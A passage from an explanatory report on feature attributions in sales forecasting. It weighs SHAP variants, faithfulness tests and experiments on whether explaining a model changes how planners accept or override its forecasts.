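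Correlated inputs cause a further difficulty. To find out what the model would forecast without knowing about the promotion, the software has to replace the promotion status with other values. The marginal approach takes these from randomly chosen past weeks, while the conditional approach takes them only from past weeks that were also holiday weeks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

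In the drinks company's data, every holiday week had a promotion. Under the conditional approach, knowing that a week has a holiday is therefore enough to know that it has a promotion, so the holiday gets most of the credit. The table shows all the results so far for the same model in the same week.

| Method | Starting level | Promotion | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ordinary week | 1,000 | +275 | +125 |
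| Fixed order, promotion first | 1,000 | +200 | +200 |
| Fixed order, holiday first | 1,000 | +350 | +50 |
| SHAP, average week, marginal | 1,060 | +220 | +120 |
| SHAP, average week, conditional | 1,060 | +120 | +220 |

All five rows add up to 1,400. A planner who saw only the last one would conclude that the promotion hardly mattered.

The marginal approach also has a weakness, because it runs the model on holiday weeks without a promotion, and the training data contain no such weeks. The resulting forecast of 1,050 is therefore an extrapolation. The rerun after the cancelled promotion is one too. It correctly shows what the model would forecast, but that forecast may be a poor guide to what customers will buy. A tool that lets planners rerun the model should warn them when they enter a combination that is missing from the data.

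### Fitting the list on a screen

A forecasting model can have hundreds of inputs, so someone has to group them. If last week's sales add 120 cases to the forecast and sales from the week before subtract 110, a line called "recent sales" shows only +10, although both inputs have large effects.

Splitting a driver can hide it too. If the software has separate inputs for the discount, the leaflet and the shop display, the promotion's 275 cases might appear as 110, 90 and 75. The holiday's 125 would then be at the top of the list. A promotion that is one decision should appear as one line, and when a planner cancels it in a rerun, the software has to switch off all its inputs.

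Most panels also show only the largest few drivers. If Anaplan cut its air-conditioner chart to the top three, the bars would stop at about 70,200 units, roughly 7,900 short of the forecast. A planner might think the software had made a mistake, or might miss the gap and assume that nothing else mattered. A line for "all other drivers" would close the gap, but it wouldn't show whether a particular small driver is included, so the planner also needs a way to open the full list.

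### When methods disagree

A company that tries two attribution methods will often get two different lists of drivers. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the inputs identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

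Some of this disagreement is harmless. The rows in the table above describe the same model and differ because they use different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only if the methods use the same starting level and the same way of leaving out inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) shows with a small worked example that correlated inputs can be enough to make two methods disagree, even if the model contains no interactions. So a company should choose the starting level and the way of leaving out inputs before it compares methods, and record both choices alongside the panel.

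Methods can agree and still all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out. For example, two methods that fill in missing promotions from random weeks will both test the model on weeks that never occur.

The bars can also change when the company replaces its model, even if the forecasts stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different kinds of models whose predictions agreed and found that it credited different inputs. A planner could therefore see "promotion +275" become "promotion +180" after a software update, with no change in the forecast or the promotion. The company should tell planners about the update before they look for a reason in the market.

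### Testing the bars on grocery sales

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes. Researchers usually have no correct attribution to compare with, so they change the inputs and check whether the forecast responds as the attribution implies.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), a preprint, applies two such tests to a neural network that forecasts grocery sales. The data come from the retailer Corporación Favorita and cover 174,685 series, each for one product in one store. For each forecast, the network uses the previous 90 days of sales and promotions.

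In the deletion test, the software ranks these daily inputs by importance and hides them one after another, starting with the most important. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should move away from its original value faster than when the software hides the inputs in random order. The insertion test starts with every input hidden and reveals the most important first, so a faithful ranking should return the forecast to its original value faster than a random order. The score in both tests is the average gap between the ranked and random curves, and it is positive when the ranking does better than the random order.

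| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation between series |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 |

Both averages are clearly above zero, and they remained so when Kechyn repeated the tests with five different random samples of background data. But the tests covered only 30 series, and the results varied greatly between them. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the ranking would have done worse than random for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn warns against assuming that the method explains every series equally well. A planner looking at one product can't tell from the average whether the bars for that product are reliable.

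Other reasons for caution are that the paper has a single author, has not been peer reviewed, and has a placeholder where the link to its code should be. The ranking in the tests also appears to come from a SHAP estimate for individual days, whereas the paper's main proposal is a fixed-order breakdown into groups such as trend and promotion. The positive results therefore don't directly support the bars a planner would see. Beating a random order is also not hard, and a rule that ranked the most recent days first might do it too.

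Hiding inputs can also create weeks unlike any in the model's training data, so the forecast may change because the week is unusual rather than because the hidden input matters. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy in which researchers remove the top-ranked inputs, train a new model and measure how much less accurate it is. This avoids the unusual weeks, but it takes much more computing and tests a different model from the one the planners use.

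Another limitation of deletion and insertion tests is that they check the ranking of the bars but not their size. The soft drink's bars would pass because they rank the promotion above the holiday, and removing the promotion first lowers the forecast by 350 cases, while removing the holiday first lowers it by 200. But a planner who subtracted the 275 cases shown on the promotion's bar to estimate the forecast without the promotion would be 75 cases off.

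A measure called infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey also describe, does catch this error. It compares the change that the bars predict with the change in the model's forecast, squares the difference and averages over many changes. For the soft drink there are three changes to test:

| Change | Predicted by the bars | Change in the model's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | −275 | −350 | 75 |
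| No holiday | −125 | −200 | 75 |
| Neither | −400 | −400 | 0 |

The average squared difference is 3,750, and its square root is about 61 cases. This is probably the most useful test for a company, because the result is in cases and the company can choose changes that happen in practice, such as cancelled promotions and late price cuts. The company should look at the results for each product type as well as the average.

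### What the model used and what sold the drinks

A bar can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about why customers buy. Suppose the drinks company runs most of its promotions in warm weeks and the model has no temperature data. The model will then attribute sales caused by the heat to the promotion. "Promotion +275" accurately describes how the model reached 1,400, but the company wouldn't lose 275 cases, or 350, by dropping the promotion in a hot week.

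This matters most when someone uses the panel for something other than checking the forecast. A marketing manager might take the 275 cases as the return on the promotion and decide to run more promotions. To find out what promotions add, the company would need an experiment, such as running them in some randomly chosen stores and not in others.

In Kechyn's grocery model, the label "promotion" could easily mislead planners. The network's inputs include past promotions but not those planned for the days it is forecasting, so the label would refer to the last 90 days, while most planners would assume it meant next week. In a sample of 40 series that were on promotion part of the time, the typical series got almost the same attribution on promotion days as on other days, and only about a fifth showed a strong effect. A planner who saw a tiny promotion bar might conclude that promotions don't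 work for the product, when in fact the model made little use of them.

### What people read into the bars

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They showed several explanations of a model that predicts disease risk to 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little about machine learning. One explanation was a bar chart of each input's overall importance to the model. The participants then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation.

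With the bar chart, 68% of participants correctly judged a statement they could check against the chart, such as which input was the most important. The bars showed how important the inputs were but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk, so participants couldn't tell whether, for example, a higher body mass index would raise the risk. Fewer than 39% recognised this, and those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

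Driver panels that show plus and minus signs avoid this mistake, but Anaplan's ranked bars make it more likely because they ignore direction. The study's participants also weren't planners, who know their products and see the same screen every week. But the explanations were accurate, so the errors came entirely from how people read them. Subtracting the 275 cases is a similar mistake, because the planner draws a conclusion that an accurate bar doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits. A panel could do this with a short note next to the bars, such as "To see the forecast without this promotion, run the model again."

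### The price of a readable model

A company could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. The usual objection is that simple models perform worse, and *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) measures the difference in one case.

The data come from a 2003 experiment with 176,961 households, in which a retailer of durable goods mailed a $10-off promotion to households chosen at random. Zhang used the results to work out which customers the retailer should target. He compared the best complex method, based on neural networks, with the best rule that fits in one sentence. That rule had three conditions, based on how much a customer had spent at Christmas, in spring and during the previous year's holiday promotion.

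The one-sentence rule earned 7.5% less profit than the neural network, or 23 cents less per customer. It earned 38 cents more per customer than sending the offer to everyone, which is about 62% of the neural network's gain over the same baseline.

Zhang also found that learning the readable rule directly from the data was more profitable than building the complex model and then simplifying it. A company that wants a readable model should therefore train one directly instead of acting on a simplified copy of its complex model.

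The 7.5% loss doesn't directly apply to demand planning. Choosing who gets a coupon is a yes-or-no decision, the data come from a single retailer more than twenty years ago, and a one-sentence rule is far simpler than a model like Prophet, which can have many parts. The loss in forecasting could be much smaller or larger. A readable model that forecasts slightly worse could still lead to better orders if planners corrected it more accurately, but the study included no planners, so it didn't test this.

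Before choosing a model, a company can run a sum-of-parts model and a complex one on the same past weeks and convert the difference in their errors into lost sales and leftover stock. If the difference is small, the sum-of-parts model is the better choice, because planners can safely subtract its lines from the forecast. If the difference is large, the company can keep the complex model and give planners a way to rerun it, with the bars as a guide to which inputs to check.

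## Whether planners accept more or less when the model is explained

Even when a model's top drivers describe it correctly, showing them may not make planners accept its forecasts more often, the way companies hope and vendors expect. In several experiments, people who saw how a model works accepted its recommendations less often, and in others the explanation made little difference.

The explanations also varied widely between experiments. In some, people saw the rule behind a recommendation, and in one they saw curves of how each input affects demand. Only one experiment split each forecast into parts that add up to it, as a driver panel does.

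### Algorithm aversion

MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines algorithm aversion as people's reluctance, conscious or not, to accept an algorithm's recommendations. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term in 2015. In experiments that Feddersen reviews, people relied less on an algorithm after they saw it make a mistake, even when it did better than human judgement.

This reluctance can be expensive. When Zara tested a tool that recommended clearance prices, managers who followed it raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE, the business school of one of the researchers who studied the tool. After Zara introduced the tool worldwide, managers began to ignore its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time.

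People may reject algorithms because they can't see how they work, in which case an explanation should help, or because they have no say in the result, in which case permission to change the number should help more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas with 280 people recruited online, who predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour.

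The model predicted demand by adding up the separate effects of six inputs, such as temperature and time of day. Some participants saw a curve for each input showing how it affects predicted demand, while others saw no explanation. Bohlen and colleagues also varied how far participants could change the model's predictions: not at all, by up to 50 bikes, or by any amount. Participants in the two restricted groups had to decide once, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model or rely on their own predictions.

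More people chose the model when they could change its predictions by up to 50 bikes. The share who did so was only slightly higher with the curves than without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 180 people faced this choice, 97 with curves and 83 without. With groups this small, an effect would have to be about 15 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

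Choosing the model was usually the better decision because it tended to predict better than the participants. Still, 68 people outperformed it, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a model's prediction after seeing it, which is a reason to let them change the prediction.

### The moving average at Tapestry

The best-known evidence against readable models comes from Tapestry, which owns the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) combines a field experiment there with 31 interviews of 14 employees, ten of whom made these allocation decisions.

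Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that, when recommendations conflicted with allocators' own first judgements, the allocators accepted more from a machine-learning model they could not follow than from a moving average they could. The moving average was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales and provided recommendations for half of the decisions. The machine-learning model provided the other half, using 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays.

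This was also the better decision. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the moving average led to more frequent stockouts, lower sales and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result partly to *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which people reject a readable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. In the interviews, allocators often told stories that connected the model's inputs to its output, and these stories led them to overrule it.

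An invented example shows how this can happen. A store sold 5, 6 and 10 handbags in the past three weeks. The algorithm uses a moving average that gives 50% weight to the latest week, 30% to the week before and 20% to the earliest. That average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.8, so the algorithm recommends eight bags. The allocator sees that last week's sales of 10 raised the recommendation. She remembers that a tour group visited the store that week, decides that the 10 was a fluke and sends six.

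She may be right, since the tour group is private information. But sales vary every week, and an allocator who looks for a reason will usually find one. With the machine-learning model, she would see only the recommendation to send eight. She might still think it too high but would have no specific figure to dispute.

The two groups of decisions came from different models, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding a model's workings raises acceptance. The moving average did not use promotions or holidays. An allocator who knew about a coming promotion therefore had good reason to change its recommendation and less reason to change the machine-learning model's. Comparing cases with similar overall performance doesn't remove this difference, since two models can be equally accurate on average but wrong in different weeks. To isolate the effect of an explanation, Tapestry would have had to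 show the same model's recommendations with and without one.

Neither group saw feature attributions. The moving average was readable because its rule was simple, and the machine-learning model came without a list of drivers. The study therefore provides no direct evidence of what would have happened if Tapestry had added a driver panel to the machine-learning model. *Harvard Business Review* later published an article based on the research under the headline "People May Be More Trusting of AI When They Can't See How It Works", according to Georgetown University's *Harvard Business Review published a new article*. The headline suggests that not seeing how a model works may increase trust, but the effect in the study could have come from the model itself.

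### Colleagues who helped to build the model

Allocators at Tapestry also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this *social proofing*. People who are unsure what to do often follow others who seem to know more, and an allocator who can't examine a model can still rely on the judgement of someone who does the same job. Brown reports that the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and an opaque model.

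Only one of the models had peer involvement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that involvement from the effect of the model itself. Peer involvement might have raised acceptance of the moving average just as much. Colleagues may also have improved the machine-learning model by pointing out cases it handled badly, which would have given the allocators a sound reason to accept it.

Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, a field experiment at a vending-machine business, tested a more direct form of involvement. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts. They may have felt they had a say, or the advice may have moved closer to what they already believed. The company could benefit either way if the workers' forecasts contain useful information, but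 a recommendation that only repeats the planner's opinion adds nothing.

### When the rule looks too simple

In the laboratory experiment in *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz, Fügener and Thonemann dealt with the main weakness of the Tapestry experiment by keeping the advice the same whether or not they explained the algorithm. Participants made forecasts with advice from an algorithm that was simple but the best one for the task. Those who were told how it worked understood it better than those who weren't, but they valued its advice less, used it less and performed worse.

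Because the algorithm was optimal, using it less was a mistake. The participants seem to have assumed that a simple method must be a poor one. This is easy to do in forecasting, where an average of recent sales can be hard to beat if sales fluctuate randomly around a steady level. A planner who learns that expensive software has produced an average may feel that she could have done that herself, and then adjust the forecast.

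Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (*The risk of algorithm transparency*, 2022) ran several experiments in which people received identical advice but saw algorithms of different complexity, with more or less of their workings revealed. They report that the effect of transparency depends on whether people find the algorithm's complexity appropriate for the task. Use of the advice falls sharply when people consider the algorithm too simple, and levels off at what they describe as a plateau once it seems complex enough.

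The same explanation can therefore have different effects across a company's products. If the software uses a plain average for a steady seller and a large machine-learning model for a seasonal drink, revealing the method might reduce planners' acceptance of the average but not of the machine-learning forecast, even if the average is more accurate.

### Ordering bread

In the Lehmann experiments, participants were told how an algorithm works. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for the same algorithm. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves each day before knowing how many customers would come. Researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers in the morning and can't return the unsold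 ones.

The best order is usually different from the average demand. It satisfies

F(Q) = Cᵤ / (Cᵤ + Cₒ).

Here Q is the number of loaves to order and F(Q) is the probability that demand will be Q or less. Cᵤ is the profit the shop loses on each loaf it is short, and Cₒ is the loss on each unsold loaf. If these are €3 and €1, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the shop should order enough to meet demand on three days out of four. In the more variable version of the experiment, demand was equally likely to be any number from 50 to 950. With these invented costs, the best order would be 50 + 0.75 × 900 = 725 loaves, well above the average demand of 500.

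An order of 725 looks wrong on most days. If 300 customers come, 425 loaves are left over, and anyone judging by that day would cut the next order. The participants couldn't calculate the best order with the formula because they didn't know the range of demand. The algorithm adjusted its recommendations as sales came in, and in the final five rounds with its support they were within about 3% of the best order.

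Altintas and colleagues analysed data from 609 people recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk. In each of 30 rounds, participants with access to the algorithm entered their own order, saw the algorithm's recommendation and chose one of the two. Planners can usually settle on a number in between, but these participants couldn't. The table shows how often they chose the recommendation. The p-value column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the extra information had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

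| What participants saw with the recommendation | Chose the algorithm's order | p-value, compared with opaque |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the model (opaque) | 45.2% | |
| Reasoning behind the algorithm's design | 46.5% | 0.76 |
| Its mechanism, step by step | 39.9% | 0.074 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 0.015 |
| Running profits, the algorithm's and their own | 48.2% | 0.44 |

Only the full explanation made a statistically significant difference, reducing acceptance by nearly ten percentage points. Even this result is less certain than it looks, because making four comparisons with the opaque version increases the chance of a false positive. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the p-value for the full explanation is slightly above that.

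The 39.9% for the mechanism also appears to be a misprint. The paper reports 29.9% when demand was stable (48 people) and 46.1% when it was variable (47 people), which gives a weighted average of 37.9%. That lower figure also fits the reported p-value much better. The slightly higher acceptance in the performance-feedback group could reflect who took part, because the researchers recruited that group in September 2022, four months after the others.

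In this experiment, accepting more of the algorithm's recommendations meant making better decisions. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed it (3% more with stable demand and 27% more with variable demand).

Altintas and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that people who could reproduce the algorithm's calculation wrongly believed they could improve on it. This "computational overconfidence", as they call it, closely resembles the overconfident troubleshooting at Tapestry, and the evidence is cleaner because every group received advice from the same algorithm. But the participants had about half an hour with an unfamiliar task, while a planner who sees the same model every week has time to learn that her corrections don't help.

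### Trust and use

At the end of the bread experiment, participants rated their trust in the algorithm on a seven-point scale. Those who had seen the running profits rated it 4.84 on average, compared with 4.09 in the opaque group. But their acceptance was only three percentage points higher, and that difference could easily be due to chance. People facing variable demand trusted the algorithm less than those facing stable demand but followed it more often, perhaps because they had even less trust in their own judgment.

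Earlier forecasting research found a similar gap. In a 2013 study by Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, cited by Altintas and colleagues, people said they trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, but they did not necessarily move their forecasts closer to its advice. A company that surveys planners about their trust in a model may therefore learn little about how they will use its forecasts.

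Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes experiments that measured trust through behaviour. The researchers used the *weight of advice*, which compares how far a person moves with how far the advice was from their first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a planner first expects 1,500 cases, sees a baseline forecast of 1,400 and settles on 1,450, the weight given to the model is 0.5. Ignoring the model gives 0, and adopting its number gives 1. The weight can also exceed 1. In one of the article's examples, a person first puts an event at 25%, sees the AI's 50% and moves to 75%, which gives a weight of 2. Some participants stopped trusting the AI after a single failure. Making the model interpretable had no significant effect on trust, while telling people how their predictions had turned out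 had a greater effect.

Other studies suggest that people respond to features of an explanation that have little to do with whether the forecast is right. According to Altintas and colleagues, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence found in 2006 that long explanations and those with more informative content were more effective. In a 2008 study by Önkal and colleagues, which Feddersen cites, people preferred forecasts that a person had adjusted over purely statistical ones, particularly when a person had also written an explanation. In panels where a language model turns the drivers into prose, the company can make the text as long and as human-sounding as it likes, and those qualities alone may persuade planners.

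### Splitting a forecast into its parts

Feddersen's own experiment comes closest to testing a driver panel. He asked online workers, most of whom had or wanted jobs in management or sales, to each review three 14-day forecasts for food products sold at Walmart. The forecasts came from Prophet, the sum-of-parts model.

The opaque version of the tool showed past sales and the forecast. The decomposed version also showed the parts that made up the forecast for any day the user selected. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, it started with a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about 70. Both versions let users change the forecast for individual days. The adjustable version also let them change the parts, such as by dragging the Monday effect up or redrawing the yearly pattern.

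Feddersen measured the size of the changes as

adjustment volume = Σ |baseline forecast − final forecast| / Σ |baseline forecast − actual sales|.

A volume of 0.38 means that the user moved the forecast up or down by 38 units for every 100 units of model error. The table also shows the final forecast's error as a multiple of the model's error.

| Version | Participants | Adjustment volume | Forecasts changed | Relative error | Standard deviation of relative error |
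|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 75 | 0.38 | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Decomposed | 77 | 0.25 | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Adjustable | 78 | 0.32 | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 |

People who saw the forecast broken into parts made smaller changes, but average error did not differ statistically significantly between the three versions. In all three, users' changes made the forecasts slightly worse. The decomposed version had the smallest spread of errors, so it may have prevented some of the worst overrides.

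The average volume can mislead because it combines how often users changed forecasts with how much they changed them. Users of the adjustable version left 38% of forecasts untouched, far more than users of the other versions, but made larger changes to the rest. Dividing the volume by the share of forecasts changed gives an average change of about 0.52 for the adjustable version, compared with 0.44 for the opaque version and 0.32 for the decomposed one. Changing a weekly pattern moves every affected day at once, and four of the five largest changes in the experiment came from users who had edited the parts.

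These numbers don't support a firm conclusion, because some of the gap between 0.38 and 0.25 may come from the people in each group rather than from the display. Feddersen offered the versions as separate jobs on Mechanical Turk, and workers could choose among them. The opaque version had fewer instructions, so it paid more per hour, and its places filled much faster. He suspects that experienced workers picked it. Such workers would also have noticed that the bonus rewarded improvements and didn't penalise mistakes, so they risked nothing by making almost any change.

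Feddersen had planned to include a forecast with a known error. He would have changed one product's recent history so that sales were 30% higher on Mondays and 20% lower on Tuesdays, without updating the model. Users would have heard about recent changes on those days and then had to find and correct the weekly pattern. The task could have shown whether seeing a forecast's parts helps people make a justified override. But about half of the ten people in a pre-test found some crucial part of the experiment confusing, so he removed the task.

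In one unplanned case, the model's forecast for a product was visibly too low, and users improved it considerably. Overrides helped on average only for products where Prophet did worse than a simple benchmark, and they did serious damage only where Prophet did much better. These results suggest that people without special knowledge could sometimes see that a forecast was wrong by comparing it with past sales.

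Users' opinions did not predict their performance well. Users were most satisfied with the opaque version (5.13), followed by the decomposed version (4.74) and the adjustable one (4.31). Those with the adjustable version also reported understanding the model least, although they had the most ways to explore it. Many users of the decomposed and adjustable versions wrote that they saw the tool's value but needed more time or explanation. Planners would have that time, so the experiment may understate what they could do with a decomposed forecast after some training.

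### Errors by AI and by older models

Planners already have expectations about a tool when they see its explanations. McKinley and colleagues found that people react more strongly to errors from AI systems than to errors from traditional models, and they report that the label alone can change how people interpret an error. Managers responded differently to AI systems and traditional models that performed identically.

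Aloysius, one of the researchers, says people are more disappointed when AI fails because they think of it as having more data and more complex methods. This fits the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, in which people valued advice less when its source seemed too simple. People may be more willing to accept a model that seems sophisticated while its forecasts are good, but react worse to it when they are not. This also helps reconcile the findings with those from Tapestry, where allocators preferred the machine-learning model. The Tapestry experiment compared how often people accepted two models that performed about equally well, while McKinley and colleagues looked at how people responded when a model performed badly.

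Larger overrides of a poor AI forecast could lead to better or worse decisions, depending on whether the planner overshoots. In the study, managers generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. If a model regularly forecasts 100 cases too many, a planner who subtracts 90 does better than one who subtracts 40, but subtracting more than 200 would be worse than leaving the forecast unchanged.

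If a company renames its "system forecast" an "AI forecast" when it adds a driver panel, planners may react to the new name rather than the drivers.

### Why an explanation can push either way

Much of the difference between the experiments is probably due to how simple the model looked. People who saw a moving average or a short decision procedure could repeat the calculation, and many thought they could do better. Users of Feddersen's tool saw several graphs and a sum that changed every day. He suggests that this complexity may have intimidated some of them, particularly those with the adjustable version, into leaving the forecasts alone.

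A driver panel could have either effect. The line "1,000 + 275 + 125 = 1,400" looks like arithmetic a planner could do on paper, even if the model behind it combines hundreds of decision trees. The panel might make a complex model seem as easy to beat as a moving average. None of these experiments tested this, so a company that shortens its panel to make it easier to use should check whether overrides increase.

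Acceptance also depends on what the explanation contains. In the bread experiment, acceptance barely changed when people were told why the algorithm worked as it did, but it fell when they were also shown how it calculated its orders. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), an experiment with a simulated lemonade stand, included a different kind of explanation. Its "feature-based" version named the inputs (several years of data, the player's previous sales and market demand) but not how much each one contributed. A driver panel shows how much each input contributed but not the rule that produced those amounts, so results from experiments that revealed a whole algorithm may not carry over.

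Uncertainty makes people rely on an algorithm more, at least in the bread experiment. Altintas and colleagues note that earlier research by Dietvorst and Bharti had found the opposite. It is less clear whether uncertainty also changes the effect of an explanation:

| Share choosing the algorithm's order | Stable demand | Variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Mechanism shown | 29.9% | 46.1% |
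| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% |

Showing the mechanism seems to have done more harm when demand was stable, and the full explanation more harm when demand was variable, but the groups contain only about 50 people each and neither pattern is statistically significant. The higher acceptance under variable demand also faded, from a difference of more than 25 percentage points at the start to none by the end of the 30 rounds. Altintas and colleagues think participants judged the algorithm by how closely each order matched the next day's demand, although it aimed to maximise profit over many days. A company whose software deliberately recommends extra stock could face the same problem, and explaining that aim might be more useful than listing drivers.

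The largest gap in this evidence concerns private information, meaning relevant information that planners have and the model lacks. In the experiments with bikes, bread and Walmart products, participants had little or none. Their best response was usually to accept the model's number, so any display that discouraged changes would tend to improve decisions, whether it informed people or merely intimidated them. When planners do have private information, discouraging changes can lead them to rely too much on the model.

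The allocators at Tapestry knew their stores and products, but overruling the moving average still led to worse results on average. Some of their overrides could have been excellent even if many were poor, as was the case at the car parts retailer. To test whether a driver panel helps planners tell good overrides from poor ones, an experiment would need to give people useful private information for some forecasts and none for others, then compare their overrides with and without the panel.

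## Whether drivers help people notice that the model is wrong

Planners can accept more or fewer forecasts without getting better at spotting the bad ones. To find out whether a driver panel helps planners spot bad forecasts, a company has to measure acceptance of good and bad forecasts separately. The panel helps only if acceptance falls more for bad forecasts than for good ones.

Suppose a planner at the drinks company reviews 100 forecasts, of which 80 are close enough to leave alone and 20 need changing. The table compares two invented panels with no panel.

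| | Good forecasts accepted | Bad forecasts accepted | Gap | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 points | 70 |
| Panel A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 25 points | 76 |
| Panel B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 50 points | 75 |

With Panel A, the planner makes the most right decisions, but she misses two more bad forecasts than she did without it. She accepts both good and bad forecasts more readily, which raises her number of right decisions because most of the forecasts are good. Only Panel B helps her distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, but a company that chose by the number of right decisions would pick Panel A.

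This happens with any model that is right more than half the time. If a share r of its outputs is right, and a display raises acceptance by d percentage points on right and wrong outputs alike, the share of right decisions changes by

r × d − (1 − r) × d = (2r − 1) × d.

With r = 0.8 and d = 10, that gives Panel A's six-point gain. A company could get the same gain by telling planners to override less, so a rise in correct decisions doesn't show that planners have learned to notice the model's errors.

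### Large errors at a Dutch retailer

The experiment closest to demand planning took place at Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer whose analysts wanted to understand why a complex model was sometimes badly wrong. For *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) trained a machine-learning model to predict sales at 563 stores over four-week periods from 45 inputs, such as advertising costs, staff hours and floor area. They classed about 4% of its predictions as large errors.

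An ordinary list of important inputs did little to explain these errors. The researchers made the lists with LIME, a feature attribution method that uses a simpler model to approximate the original model near a single prediction. The top-five lists for large errors were almost the same as those for reasonable predictions. Advertising costs, for example, took 18.8% of the places on the lists for large errors and 18.7% on the others. When the researchers tested questions about the errors on people from the retailer and showed them LIME's explanations, the questions made no sense to them.

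The comparison covers only which inputs were listed as top drivers. A panel that also shows each driver's size and direction could reveal more. But a planner who looks only at the drivers' names would probably notice nothing odd in a week when the forecast is badly wrong.

Lucic and colleagues therefore designed a different explanation. For each of the five most important inputs, it showed the store's value, the range of values that would have led to a reasonable prediction, and whether sales tend to rise or fall as that input increases. In the paper's example, a store's advertising costs were 18,161, above the range of 8,290 to 15,322. The other four inputs were also above their ranges.

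Forty-four people saw these explanations and 31 saw none. Slightly more than half worked for the retailer, in jobs from data science to senior management, and the rest came from the University of Amsterdam. In two questions, the first group had to say from the inputs and the explanation whether a prediction would be a large error. On each, 84.1% answered correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable prediction, 75.0% were right. (The paper's conclusion gives 84.5% and 76.2%, which would fit a group of 42 people.)

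People who saw the explanations also agreed more often that they understood why the model makes large errors. They were not significantly more inclined to trust the model or support using it. The researchers recruited the two groups one after the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they started with similar attitudes.

These results concern errors that were already known. The software needs actual sales to calculate the ranges, so it can explain a miss only after the period ends. Participants who spotted the large errors were given the answer in the explanation.

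Even if the software could work out the ranges beforehand, they would make a poor alarm. All five inputs lay outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable predictions. Since only 4% of predictions are large errors, the share of alarms that would be genuine is

(0.04 × 0.48) / (0.04 × 0.48 + 0.96 × 0.24) ≈ 7.7%,

or about one in thirteen.

Ranges like these would help planners most with typing errors. If someone enters a discount of 90% instead of 9%, a normal range next to the driver makes the mistake obvious. The ranges wouldn't expose the cancelled promotion, because a promotion is a normal calendar entry. Neither Lucic and colleagues nor the better-known experiments with apartments, mazes and used cars tested whether people would catch a planted false entry. So there is little direct evidence on whether people notice false inputs, the kind of error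 that a driver panel seems best suited to expose.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The evidence is better for models that have learned something wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model added up fixed amounts for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the display.

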